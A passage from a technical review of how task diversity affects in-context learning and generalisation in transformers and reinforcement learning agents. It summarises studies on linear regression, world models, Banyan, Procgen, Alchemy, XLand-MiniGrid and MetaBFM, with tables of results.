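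More tasks also made training harder. The transformer's error typically stayed almost flat for a long time (about 35,000 training steps in one run) and then dropped sharply. The flat stretch grew longer as Kirsch and colleagues added tasks, so some networks trained on very many tasks had learned almost nothing when they reached the limit of 50,000 steps. Larger batches, meaning more sequences per weight update, shortened the flat stretch. It disappeared when the researchers made the tasks less varied by using the same label assignment for part of every batch. Diversity can therefore make a learning rule more useful but also harder to find through training.

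### A threshold in linear regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem that has a formula for the best possible answer, which makes it easier to judge how well a network learns than it is with digits. Each task is a list of eight hidden numbers, w. An example consists of eight random inputs, x, and an output, y, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus some noise. After seeing up to 15 examples from one task, a transformer has to predict the output for the next set of inputs. The researchers drew M lists from a normal distribution and used only those in training.

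Two formulas serve as standards of comparison. The first is Bayes-optimal for someone who knows that the task is one of the M training tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks, with weights that depend on how well each one fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

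The second is ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal when w can be any list from the normal distribution:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \big(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and X and y collect the inputs and outputs of the examples.

The memorising formula and ridge regression can give very different estimates in a version with a single hidden number, w. Suppose there are two training tasks, w = −1 and w = +1, and the noise has variance 0.25. A new task has w = 0.4, every input is 1, and the outputs average 0.4. After one example, the memorising formula gives 0.92 and ridge regression gives 0.32. After 16 examples, they give 1.00 and 0.39. More examples move the memorising formula's estimate towards the nearest training task, w = +1, and away from the correct value of 0.4.

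Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, M, while keeping the total number of training sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising formula, excellent on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As M grew, it moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, including tasks halfway between two training tasks. The memorising formula was still much worse than ridge regression at that point, so the transformer's result was not simply due to the training tasks filling the task space.

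When the total number of training sequences is fixed, adding tasks leaves fewer sequences for each, about 3,900 with 32,768 tasks compared with 2 million with 64. The researchers therefore doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences for each number of tasks by increasing the batch size. Between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the transformer less like ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks or more, it made the transformer more like ridge regression. They call the point where the effect reverses, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the task diversity threshold. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

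The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of w, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 numbers to about 65,000 for 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and enlarging that transformer raised it. Kirsch and colleagues, by contrast, found that only large networks learned to generalise. The two findings are compatible if a network needs a certain size to carry out a learning rule at all, and any extra size lets it memorise more tasks.

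Above the threshold, the transformer was not Bayes-optimal for its training distribution, because the memorising formula would have given a lower training error. The theory of Ortega and colleagues describes a network that has reached the best solution, but this transformer's useful ability came from not reaching it.

### Whether the ability fades with longer training

If a network generalises only because it has not finished memorising, it should lose the ability with further training. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training the small transformer four times as long, for 2 million steps. Below the threshold, its predictions approached ridge regression and then moved away again. Above the threshold, they kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, and the researchers concluded that underfitting was not the whole explanation. They caution that training was finite and that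 the size of the weight updates was gradually reduced.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion. They analysed the same regression problem for kernel machines, which are simpler learners with a fixed set of features, so their progress can be calculated. With 16 training tasks, a kernel machine first learned the average of the tasks, then came close to ridge regression, and finally memorised the training tasks. Its error on new tasks fell and then rose. The theory agreed with experiments up to 50,000 samples, and they used it to extend the curve to a trillion.

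The example with one hidden number shows why ridge regression comes first. The tasks −1 and +1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the same as the standard normal distribution. A learner that has picked up only the mean and the variance can't distinguish the two, so it should use ridge regression. To discover that w is never 0.4, it has to pick up finer statistics of the collection, which takes more data. Turnbull and Simon then trained transformers on collections from which they had removed such finer statistics, keeping the number of tasks the same, and the transformers began memorising much later. They conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how closely the collection resembles a normal distribution. This result covers only one regression problem, but it is a reason to be wary of measuring diversity by counting tasks.

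*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in transformers trained on other problems, namely regression, classification and guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. The experiments varied the number of tasks and the length of training. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks began closer to the generalising solution and later moved to the memorising one. The training time before this switch grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If that trend continues, a network above the threshold of Raventós and colleagues might still switch, but only after far more training than anyone has given it, and no finite training run can rule this out.

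In two theoretical papers, more diverse training tasks preserve in-context learning over the training lengths covered. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on test data rises during training with a diversity of 10 and falls steadily with a diversity of 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) divides a fixed total of 1.2 million training prompts among 24 to 192 tasks. As the number of tasks grows, performance on new tasks approaches performance on the training tasks, although one of the two learners loses some accuracy on the training tasks.

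In-context learning fades during training in some cases, but in others it develops after a network has first relied on its weights. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports both patterns. When the task stayed highly stable during training, networks classifying handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset started by using the examples in front of them and gradually came to rely on their weights. On a sine-wave regression problem with moderate stability, the networks relied on their weights first and on the examples later. In-context learning may also give way to a strategy that combines both sources of information. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the networks ended up using the labels in the context together with associations stored in their weights. This combined strategy and in-context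 learning existed side by side from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarises two of several explanations researchers have offered for why in-context learning can give way to answers stored in a network's weights. In one, the network acquires in-context learning faster than it can store answers, and a penalty on the in-context mechanism later makes it favour the stored answers. In the other, in-context learning is more accurate for rare classes until the network has seen enough examples of a class to predict more accurately from its weights.

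All of these accounts require something the network could memorise. In the main experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), every context had its own rule for assigning labels, and the total of about 410 million rules was far too many to store. Slow fading appeared instead in a separate experiment where memorising was possible. None of these studies trained an agent by reward, so they don't show that adaptive agents lose their ability in the same way. They do suggest that a designer who trains on a fixed list of tasks should test the agent on held-out tasks throughout training, and that a generator that keeps producing new tasks is safer.

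### Diversity and length of experience in world models

Regression tasks are far simpler than an environment an agent could move through. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, put the same question to world models, here networks that receive a record of observations and actions and predict the next observation. They distinguish environment recognition, in which the network works out which stored environment it is in, from environment learning, in which it builds up its predictions from the record itself. Under simplifying assumptions (a finite number of states, and a record that covers them evenly), they derived upper limits on the error of each in a new environment:

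$$\text{recognition:}\quad \min\Big[\frac{c\,(N-1)}{\sqrt{T}},\; D\Big] + B \qquad\qquad \text{learning:}\quad \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}$$

N is the number of training environments, T the length of the record, and D the largest difference between any two training environments. B is the mismatch between the new environment and the closest one the network has stored, c is a constant, and C grows with the complexity of the environment. A longer record reduces the error of learning towards zero, but B remains in the error of recognition however long the record is. On the training environments, where B is close to zero, a larger N raises the limit for recognition but does not change the limit for learning, so training on many simple environments should favour learning. Because these are limits on the errors and not the errors themselves, comparing them gives a reason to expect a change but does not prove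 that one occurs.

In the first experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of a cart with a pole balanced on it. Gravity, the two masses and the length of the pole varied between environments. The networks were trained on 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 environments, using 96,000 to 128,000 recordings for each network. The network trained on one environment did not adapt, and the one trained on four predicted well in those four but badly elsewhere. A network trained on 16 environments from a wide range of settings did about as well as one trained on 8,000 from a narrow range, and both did much worse than one trained on 8,000 from the wide range. The number of environments and how much they differed therefore both mattered. The four-environment network's ability to adapt also seemed to fade during training, since an early copy predicted unseen environments considerably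 better than the fully trained one.

The second experiment used mazes with varying floor plans, textures and objects. It separately varied the number of mazes (128 or 32,000) and the length of each recording (100 or 10,000 steps), while keeping the total training data at 320 million frames. The table shows how accurately the next image was predicted, in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of 3 roughly halves the squared error.

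| Training mazes | Steps per recording | New mazes, after 1 step | New mazes, after 10,000 steps | Training mazes, after 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 100 | 18.01 | 19.63 | 21.77 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 18.45 | 20.31 | 20.48 |
| 128 | 10,000 | 17.54 | 21.52 | 26.00 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 16.37 | 24.65 | 25.05 |

Going from 128 to 32,000 training mazes improved the final prediction in new mazes by 0.68 with short recordings and by 3.13 with long ones. Diversity helped much more when the network had time to use information from the maze, as with the lifetimes in Lange and Sprekeler's bandits. The network that ended up best in new mazes was the worst of the four after one step, so testing only first predictions would have given the wrong ranking.

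Two further checks support the idea that this network was learning its surroundings. When the researchers shuffled some of the observations in the record, its predictions worsened more than those of the network trained on 128 mazes. It also did better after brief further training in simulated homes, scoring 21.89 after 1,000 steps in a new home, compared with 20.94 for the network trained on 128 mazes and 19.74 for one with no maze training. Modelling the world is one of the marks of agency, and here diversity helped a network model a place it had never seen. But the network took no actions, and a scripted guide with some random noise moved through the mazes instead, so the experiment can't show whether diversity leads a network to seek information or use it for a purpose.

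### Banyan: layouts, objects and recipes

Reinforcement learning researchers had already varied the number of levels in the Procgen games and the size of the task pool in XLand, mostly to test agents with frozen weights. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, studied how task diversity affects an agent that keeps training as its tasks change. They built a grid world, Banyan, in which they could vary three features of a task independently.

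The agent moves around a grid of 6 × 6 cells with walls and objects. It can carry one object at a time, combine two objects by putting them next to each other, or transform a single one. Each task names a goal object that the agent has to obtain, which may take a long chain of combinations and transformations. The agent sees the whole grid and the goal, but not the recipe. Some wrong combinations use up an object and end the attempt with a penalty. The three features are the layout of the walls, the objects that appear in the recipe, and the recipe's structure, meaning which steps it has and in what order they depend on each other. (The paper calls the structure a topology.)

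Banyan does not test in-context adaptation across trials. The agent starts each attempt with a blank memory and a newly drawn task, so every episode has a single trial. Anything the agent carries from one task to another has to be in its weights. The results can therefore limit claims about what diversity does for continued training, but they can't refute the finding that agents with fixed weights adapt when they get several trials.

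### One change of tasks

In every condition of the first experiment, agents trained for 100 million steps on one collection of tasks and then for another 100 million on a second. Seth and colleagues varied the number of layouts (1 to 10,000), object assignments (1 to 10,000) or recipe structures (1 to 256) in the first collection, changing one at a time. The second collection was always the same size and consisted of held-out items from the same generator. They ran each condition ten times with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and three times with another algorithm, PQN.

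The main measure is the success rate at the start of the second collection minus that at the end of the first. The drop was large when there was little diversity. It approached zero as any of the three features became more diverse, so the agents began the new tasks about as well as they had finished the old ones. Their weights had hardly changed by then, so this is close to zero-shot generalisation. It is also a modest example of one mark of agency, pursuing a goal across changed circumstances, though the new circumstances came from a familiar generator.

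After training on the second collection, agents remembered the tasks in the first markedly better if it had contained more recipe structures. Extra layouts and objects made no visible difference, even though there were up to 10,000 of them and at most 256 structures. Counting only the total number of tasks would have hidden this difference between the features. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent that knows the order of steps in a recipe can reuse it in another room or with other objects, but a new structure needs a new order.

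The researchers repeated the experiment in PointMass, where the agent steers a point through continuous space and pushes objects together. They varied only the assignment of objects, using from 1 to 1,000 different assignments. The drop in success when the tasks changed shrank from about 0.95 to about 0.5, so diversity helped there too, but a large gap remained.

### Ten collections in a row

The second experiment used ten collections in turn, with 100 million steps on each. Every collection paired n of the longest recipes with n layouts, for n² combinations, up to 65,536. No layout, long recipe structure or combination of objects appeared in more than one collection. The researchers never reset the network between collections.

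At n = 16, the agent kept getting better at learning new collections. Its success rate at the end of the first was about 0.69, and at the end of the tenth about 0.94. At n = 256, it started each new collection at the level it had just reached, but then hardly improved. It finished the third at about 0.79 and the tenth at about 0.81. The final success rate on the tenth collection fell steadily as diversity rose beyond 16:

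| Recipes and layouts per collection, n | Success at the end of the tenth collection |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.81 |

The agent with n = 256 got better at tasks it was no longer training on. Its success on the first collection was about 0.77 when it moved on and about 0.93 after training on all ten. By the end, it did better on the first collection, which it had last trained on 900 million steps earlier, than on the one it had just finished.

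Seth and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network kept getting better at what all the collections have in common, which hindered it from learning what is particular to each new one. They suggest that this may be a form of primacy bias, in which the features a network learns first shape everything it learns afterwards, but they did not test this explanation.

A simpler possibility is that the more diverse agents had too little practice on each recipe. The training budget was fixed, so the agent had about 6.25 million steps per long recipe at n = 16 and only about 390,000 at n = 256. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with n = 256 was ahead at the end of the first collection, at 0.77 against 0.69. But every stage had the same length, so the more diverse agents might have caught up with more time on each collection.

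### Attempts to remove the plateau

The researchers tried three methods designed for agents that learn continually. Continual backpropagation regularly replaces the least useful units of the network with new ones, in case the network has lost its capacity to change. Replay adds 20 percent more training, all of it on earlier collections. The third method gives each collection its own output layer on top of a shared network. None of the three methods restored steady improvement at high diversity. With separate output layers, success also fell to about 0.1 at every change of collection, and the improvement on old tasks disappeared.

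Larger networks did not help either. Seth and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of sizes, and in all of them the agent learned least over the sequence at n = 256. Replacing the recurrent memory with a transformer gave the same pattern. Poor tuning does not obviously explain this, since they had chosen the main agent's training settings on collections with 128 long recipes, much closer to the diverse end of the range.

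They also ran the experiment in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulation. The goal is always to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one, and a program generates the arrangement of shapes, joints and thrusters. Success rates were lower than in Banyan, but again the agent kept improving at intermediate diversity and levelled off with 65,536 tasks per collection. Later training harmed performance on the first collection when each collection held 1 or 256 tasks and improved it when each held 65,536, so the effect does not depend on Banyan's recipes.

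Most of the results for ten collections come from only three training runs per condition, and those with the transformer come from five. In Lange and Sprekeler's thousand networks, identical training gave widely varying results near a boundary between two solutions, so the exact level at which diversity stops helping and starts to hurt is uncertain. The whole effect is unlikely to be chance, given the steady decline from n = 16 to n = 256 and the similar pattern in Kinetix. Seth and colleagues note that they changed one component at a time, so a combination of methods might still work, and that much larger networks might behave differently.

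## Procedurally generated benchmarks

Banyan and Kinetix get their tasks from a level generator, a program that builds each level through random choices. A number called a seed fixes those choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. An experimenter can train an agent on 500 seeds and test it on others. Because both sets of levels come from the same generator, a gap between the training and test scores shows how far the agent has overfitted to its training levels.

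Most earlier work on game-playing agents used the same games for training and testing. The standard benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, is a collection of Atari games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) object in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that these agents keep meeting nearly identical situations, so a high score could come from skill or from a roughly memorised route. Some researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by adding randomness, such as random starts, but this often failed in experiments with generated mazes that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) cite in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

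Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues imitated the Atari set-up by training agents on a fixed sequence of generated levels. An agent moved on to the next level when it finished one and went back to the beginning if it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then put levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

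### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built at OpenAI. A character starts at the left-hand end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right-hand end without touching an obstacle. The generator varies the layout, including the number of sections, their length and height, and how many obstacles they contain. The coin earns the only reward. (Since it is always at the far right, a high score fits an agent that has learned to find coins and equally one that has learned to run right.)

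The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers did the same in RandomMazes, where the agent searches a maze up to 25 cells wide but sees only the 9 × 9 patch around it. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents solved.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | RandomMazes, training levels | RandomMazes, new levels |
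| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

With 100 training levels, the CoinRun agent solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap had almost disappeared. In the mazes, the gap was still 12 points at 16,000 levels and closed only at about 128,000. The researchers suggest that generalisation is harder in the mazes because the agent has to remember what it has seen, which CoinRun does not require.

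The number of levels needed also depends on the network and how it is trained. After training on 2,000 CoinRun levels, a smaller network solved 75.6 percent of new levels, while the larger network in the table solved 90.9 percent. With a fixed set of 500 training levels, several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or covering random patches of the picture, improved performance on new levels. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these.

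Adding levels can also raise the score on the training levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with coins scattered over a larger level, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. In supervised learning, performance on the training data usually falls as the training set grows. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues attribute the later rise in training score to an implicit curriculum, in which levels vary in difficulty and an agent with more of them is more likely to learn skills that transfer between training levels. The training score may dip in the middle because agents have too many levels to memorise but too few to learn a general skill, though the experiment does not test this.

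### Procgen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the experiment to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Its generators vary the layout, the images, and where and when objects appear, while the aim of each game stays the same. The researchers trained separate agents for each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each. In almost every game the agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels again raised the training score. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, and the smallest one hardly learned at all.

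Training on more tasks delayed learning in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, where an answer from one task was no use in another. The levels of a Procgen game, by contrast, share an aim, controls and most of their mechanics, so practice on one level also helps with the others.

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that measured how far better methods could make up for a shortage of training levels. Entrants submitted training code, which the organisers ran on the 16 games and four secret ones, with only 8 million steps per game. On a scale from about 0 to 1, the best entry scored 0.77 with unlimited levels and 0.61 with 200, while the organisers' baseline scored 0.37 and 0.20. The winning team used a newer training algorithm and altered copies of the images, among other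 changes. Learning quickly from endless new levels and generalising from a few were partly separate abilities. The entry ranked second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200, and the one ranked seventh came second.

The choice of training levels matters as well as their number. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes prioritized level replay, a curriculum that estimates how much an agent could still learn from each level it has seen and replays the most promising ones more often. Without making the pool of levels more diverse, this method significantly reduced the gap between training and test scores in 7 of the 16 Procgen games compared with picking levels at random, and in 10 when combined with a method that alters the images.

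### Generalising without adapting

The CoinRun agent had no memory. It chose each action from the current picture, which had the agent's speed painted into one corner. Its score of 98 percent on new levels therefore can't come from in-context adaptation, because it couldn't retain anything about a level. It didn't need to, since the screen showed the next obstacle when the agent had to deal with it, like a sign over the correct door in the two-door room.

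Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues also designed the other Procgen games to need as little memory as possible, and they say that success depends mainly on recognising what matters on the screen and responding with the right movements. In RandomMazes, however, an agent that sees only a patch of the maze has to search and remember where it has been, so it learns about that particular maze within a single trial. But the score shows only whether the agent got out. Without a second trial in the same maze, we can't tell whether it would have taken a shorter route, as Duan and colleagues' agent did.

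Procgen is good evidence that varied layouts and images make an agent pursue the same aim in unfamiliar levels, though these levels come from the same generator as the training levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator made the training levels.

### Alchemy

A benchmark for adaptation has to hide something that the agent can find out only by acting. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a game that does this. Each episode has ten one-minute trials, and in each trial the agent gets three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with them its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent collects the points by dropping the stone into the cauldron. The brightness of a marker on the stone shows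 its value, but the agent has to use the potions to find out what they do.

The chemistry consists of the potions' effects and the stones' values. It stays the same for all ten trials of an episode and changes with every episode. The 167,424 possible chemistries have a good deal in common. The eight stone appearances that can occur in an episode form the corners of a cube, and each colour of potion moves stones in one direction along parallel edges. Potions come in three fixed pairs with opposite effects, so an agent that has seen what the red potion does can infer what the green one does without trying it. Some edges may be missing, so a stone may have to become less like the target before reaching it.

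Because the designers know exactly how the game generates chemistries, they could build an ideal observer. This program tracks every chemistry consistent with the evidence and searches for the best actions in the current trial. They also built an oracle, which is given the chemistry at the start, and a random player, which dips a stone into potions at random until the stone is worth 15 points. The trained agents were VMPO, with a transformer, and IMPALA, with a recurrent network.

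| Player | Average score per episode |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO agent | 156.2 |
| VMPO agent, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random player | 145.7 |
| IMPALA agent | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scored only 4 points less than the oracle, so a good player loses almost no points by having to discover the chemistry. Yet both agents scored about the same as the random player. VMPO did no better in a symbolic version that lists the stones and potions and lets the agent choose a combination directly, so difficulty with seeing and moving does not explain the low scores.

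Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation. The agents trained for 4.4 million episodes in the three-dimensional game and a billion in the symbolic one, where they met each chemistry about 6,000 times on average. They could have learned the structure the chemistries share, or even learned to recognise individual chemistries, but they didn't do either.

Wang, King and colleagues then found that VMPO used no fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer because by then it knew which ones it needed. The ideal observer could have worked out the chemistry from the results of VMPO's dipping, but VMPO made no use of that information. VMPO's choices were also closer to those of an artificial player that ignored the pairing of opposite potions than to those of one that used it.

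To find the cause, the researchers gave the agent extra inputs in the symbolic game. With the true chemistry, its score came very close to the ideal observer's. With only a list of the chemistries still possible, its score rose by nearly as much, and its potion use now fell over the episode. So the agent could act on a chemistry when given one, and could carry out useful tests when something else kept track of the results.

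Another change required no extra inputs at test time. During training, the researchers also rewarded the network for predicting how many stones and potions of each kind were present and, with less effect, what the current chemistry was. With these prediction tasks, the symbolic agent approached the ideal observer's score, and it also used fewer potions in later trials. The prediction tasks also helped a great deal in the three-dimensional game, but the best scores there still required extra inputs.

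The distribution of chemistries was the same before and after this change. Doing well on it had always required learning, but training by reward alone had produced a habit that earned about half the possible reward. Duan and colleagues had seen something similar when their network matched the Gittins player only after learning to imitate it. Wang, King and colleagues analysed only one agent in this detail, so their result shows that diversity can fail to produce adaptation, but not how often it fails.

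### Hidden rules and surface statistics

The Alchemy agents failed visibly, but an agent can also score well on held-out tasks without having learned the rules that generated them, because learning the statistical patterns those rules produce may be enough. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) designed a test that distinguishes learning the rules from learning the patterns.

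Their game uses a 7 × 7 board of covered tiles. One red tile is visible at the start, and the player has to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. A small set of rules, applied repeatedly, arranges the red tiles as a chain, a tree or a loop. A chain, for example, grows from the starting tile in both directions along a straight line. A player who has worked out that the red tiles form a chain knows that the remaining ones lie further along that line.

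For comparison, the researchers made boards that looked similar but did not come from the rules. They trained a network on the rule-made boards to predict the colour of a hidden tile from all the others. Starting from a random board, they reset one tile after another according to the network's predictions, going over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards did not differ significantly from the rule-made boards in how many tiles were red or how often neighbouring tiles matched, but most of the underlying shapes were gone.

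They used RL² to train one recurrent agent on each kind of board for a million episodes, then tested each agent on held-out boards of the same kind. They also recruited 50 people, 25 for each kind of board, who played 24 boards without any training.

People did better than the agents on the rule-made boards but worse on the imitations. On the rule-made boards, people found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a game than in the first, as one would expect if they first identify the shape and then follow it. The agents' rate fell on these boards but rose on the imitations, where people did not improve. In one chain that the researchers show move by move, people made no mistakes once they had recognised it, while the agents kept choosing tiles off the line.

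People beat the agents on both kinds of board, so the agents might simply have been poor players. Kumar and colleagues therefore replaced the first layer of the network with a convolutional one, which favours patterns among neighbouring tiles. The new agent beat people on the imitations but still lost to them on the rule-made boards, so general weakness can't explain the difference.

The comparison between people and agents is uneven, because people brought a lifetime of experience with lines and shapes, while the agents had seen only this game. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a much richer training environment might give even a simple network the same preference for rules, though they suspect it would take too much data. Boards that match on a few statistics may also differ in others that make them easier for a network. Still, an experimenter who tested only on held-out rule-made boards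 would have seen a reasonable score and might have concluded that the agent had learned the rules.

This affects what should count as diversity. The rules produced many different boards, but the agent could handle most of them using local regularities, without inferring the rule behind each one. In Alchemy, random dipping was a similarly simple way to cope with any chemistry. More tasks from the same generator would not necessarily remove such a shortcut.

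### XLand-MiniGrid

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) provides millions of tasks with hidden rules to researchers who lack DeepMind's resources. Its system of rules and goals is based on that of XLand, which is not public, but its tasks take place in a simple grid world that can run at millions of steps per second on one graphics processor.

A rule might turn a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are on neighbouring tiles. If the goal is to have a red circle next to a green one, the agent must first put the pyramid next to the square, then carry the resulting red circle to the green one. The generator builds such tasks by picking a goal and working backwards, adding rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need, and so on.

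It also adds distractor rules that use up a needed object and produce nothing useful. Each object exists only once, so triggering one of these rules makes the trial unsolvable. Object positions change between trials, but the rules and the goal stay the same. Unlike in Banyan, the agent doesn't see the goal and gets several trials on each task. It has to experiment to find out what earns a reward and remember which combinations to avoid. A limit on the number of steps, by default three times the number of cells in the grid, discourages the agent from trying everything again in every trial.

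Nikulin and colleagues generated four collections of a million tasks each, plus three-million-task versions of the two hardest. The collections range from "trivial", in which the agent only has to find the goal, to "high", which has long chains of rules. The hardest tasks have up to 18 rules. As a baseline, they trained a recurrent agent with RL² and gave it 25 trials on each of 4,096 evaluation tasks. They recommend judging an agent by its 20th-percentile score across tasks, because easy tasks dominate the average.

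By that measure, the baseline scored far below the best possible score. On the million "high" tasks, it was still far below after a trillion training steps, 50 times as many as the Alchemy agents had. The agent didn't obviously lack tasks or practice, so the recurrent network or the training method may have limited its performance.

In another experiment, the researchers left some types of goal out of training and then tested the agent on them, which is harder than testing it on new levels from the same generator. A large gap between training and test scores remained in every collection, including the trivial one. Like the bandit player that had learned never to try the other arm, an agent trained without a type of goal has no reason to look for it, even after training on a million tasks with varied objects and rules.

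### Recent results with transformers

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a transformer-based agent, MetaBFM, on Meta-World, a suite of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The suite's largest version for testing generalisation has 45 training tasks and five held-out ones. MetaBFM did about as well as a standard meta-reinforcement learning agent on the training tasks but failed to generalise to the held-out tasks. When it followed reward in the usual way, it also largely repeated its first attempt in later trials.

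Meta-World makes different demands on an agent than Alchemy and XLand-MiniGrid do, so this result does not establish how well a current agent would do on either of those. Wang, King and colleagues had criticised Meta-World because it hides little more than a goal location, so an agent does not need to experiment carefully. Researchers still use Alchemy, now also with language models. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) presents the game as text and, in most of its experiments, clears the model's context after every episode.

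Grigsby and colleagues also measured the effects of two kinds of variety separately. In their ColorGrid, an agent moves among 81 cells, each with its own reward, and has to find the best cell and stay there. Tasks differ in how the cells are arranged, which changes where a step can lead, and in the rewards. The researchers trained a standard agent on recorded random movements, with different numbers of arrangements and reward functions, and gave it six trials on each test task. More arrangements or more reward functions improved its performance on new tasks, but closing the gap with its performance on training tasks took many of both.

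The same division appeared in a simulated walking figure. The agents trained on 10,000 versions with different bodies, motors and ground friction, all of which rewarded walking forwards. The standard agent handled new bodies, but when the test rewarded walking backwards or crouching, it did not follow the reward at all, even though the agent could observe it.

MetaBFM did adapt to these rewards, because part of its training used no task rewards. It learned a set of features φ(s) of each situation s, and a policy for many different weightings z of those features. At test time it looks for the weighting that best explains the rewards received so far,

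$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\big)^2$$

and acts on the policy for that weighting. Its network stays fixed, and only the estimate of z changes. On the new rewards it kept improving well beyond the two trials per task that it had in training. On ordinary walking, this mode was noticeably weaker than following the reward directly.

Training on the 10,000 bodies taught the standard agent to cope with different bodies, but not to pursue different goals. MetaBFM could pursue new goals because its designers had trained it on a range of artificial objectives, and a reward from outside the agent still selected among them at test time.

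## DeepMind's XLand agents

Grigsby and colleagues trained their walking agents with 10,000 bodies but only one goal. In XLand, a three-dimensional simulated world built by DeepMind, the goals, landscape, objects and other players all vary. DeepMind published an agent trained in XLand in 2021 and another, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), in 2023. The 2021 agent gets one trial on each task, so its scores measure zero-shot generalisation. AdA gets several trials and often has to discover hidden rules, so its scores measure in-context adaptation, in a far richer setting than bandits or small mazes.

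### Worlds, goals and other players

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a landscape of floors at different heights, joined by ramps, with starting positions for the players and for cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A program generates the worlds, and a landscape of 9 by 9 tiles can take more than 10¹⁶ forms. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or sends an object or a rival back to its starting place.

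The game gives each player a goal made from predicates, statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the purple sphere is near my opponent". A goal can offer several options, each of which is a list of predicates that must all be true. With φ for a predicate, a goal with two options might be

$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)$$

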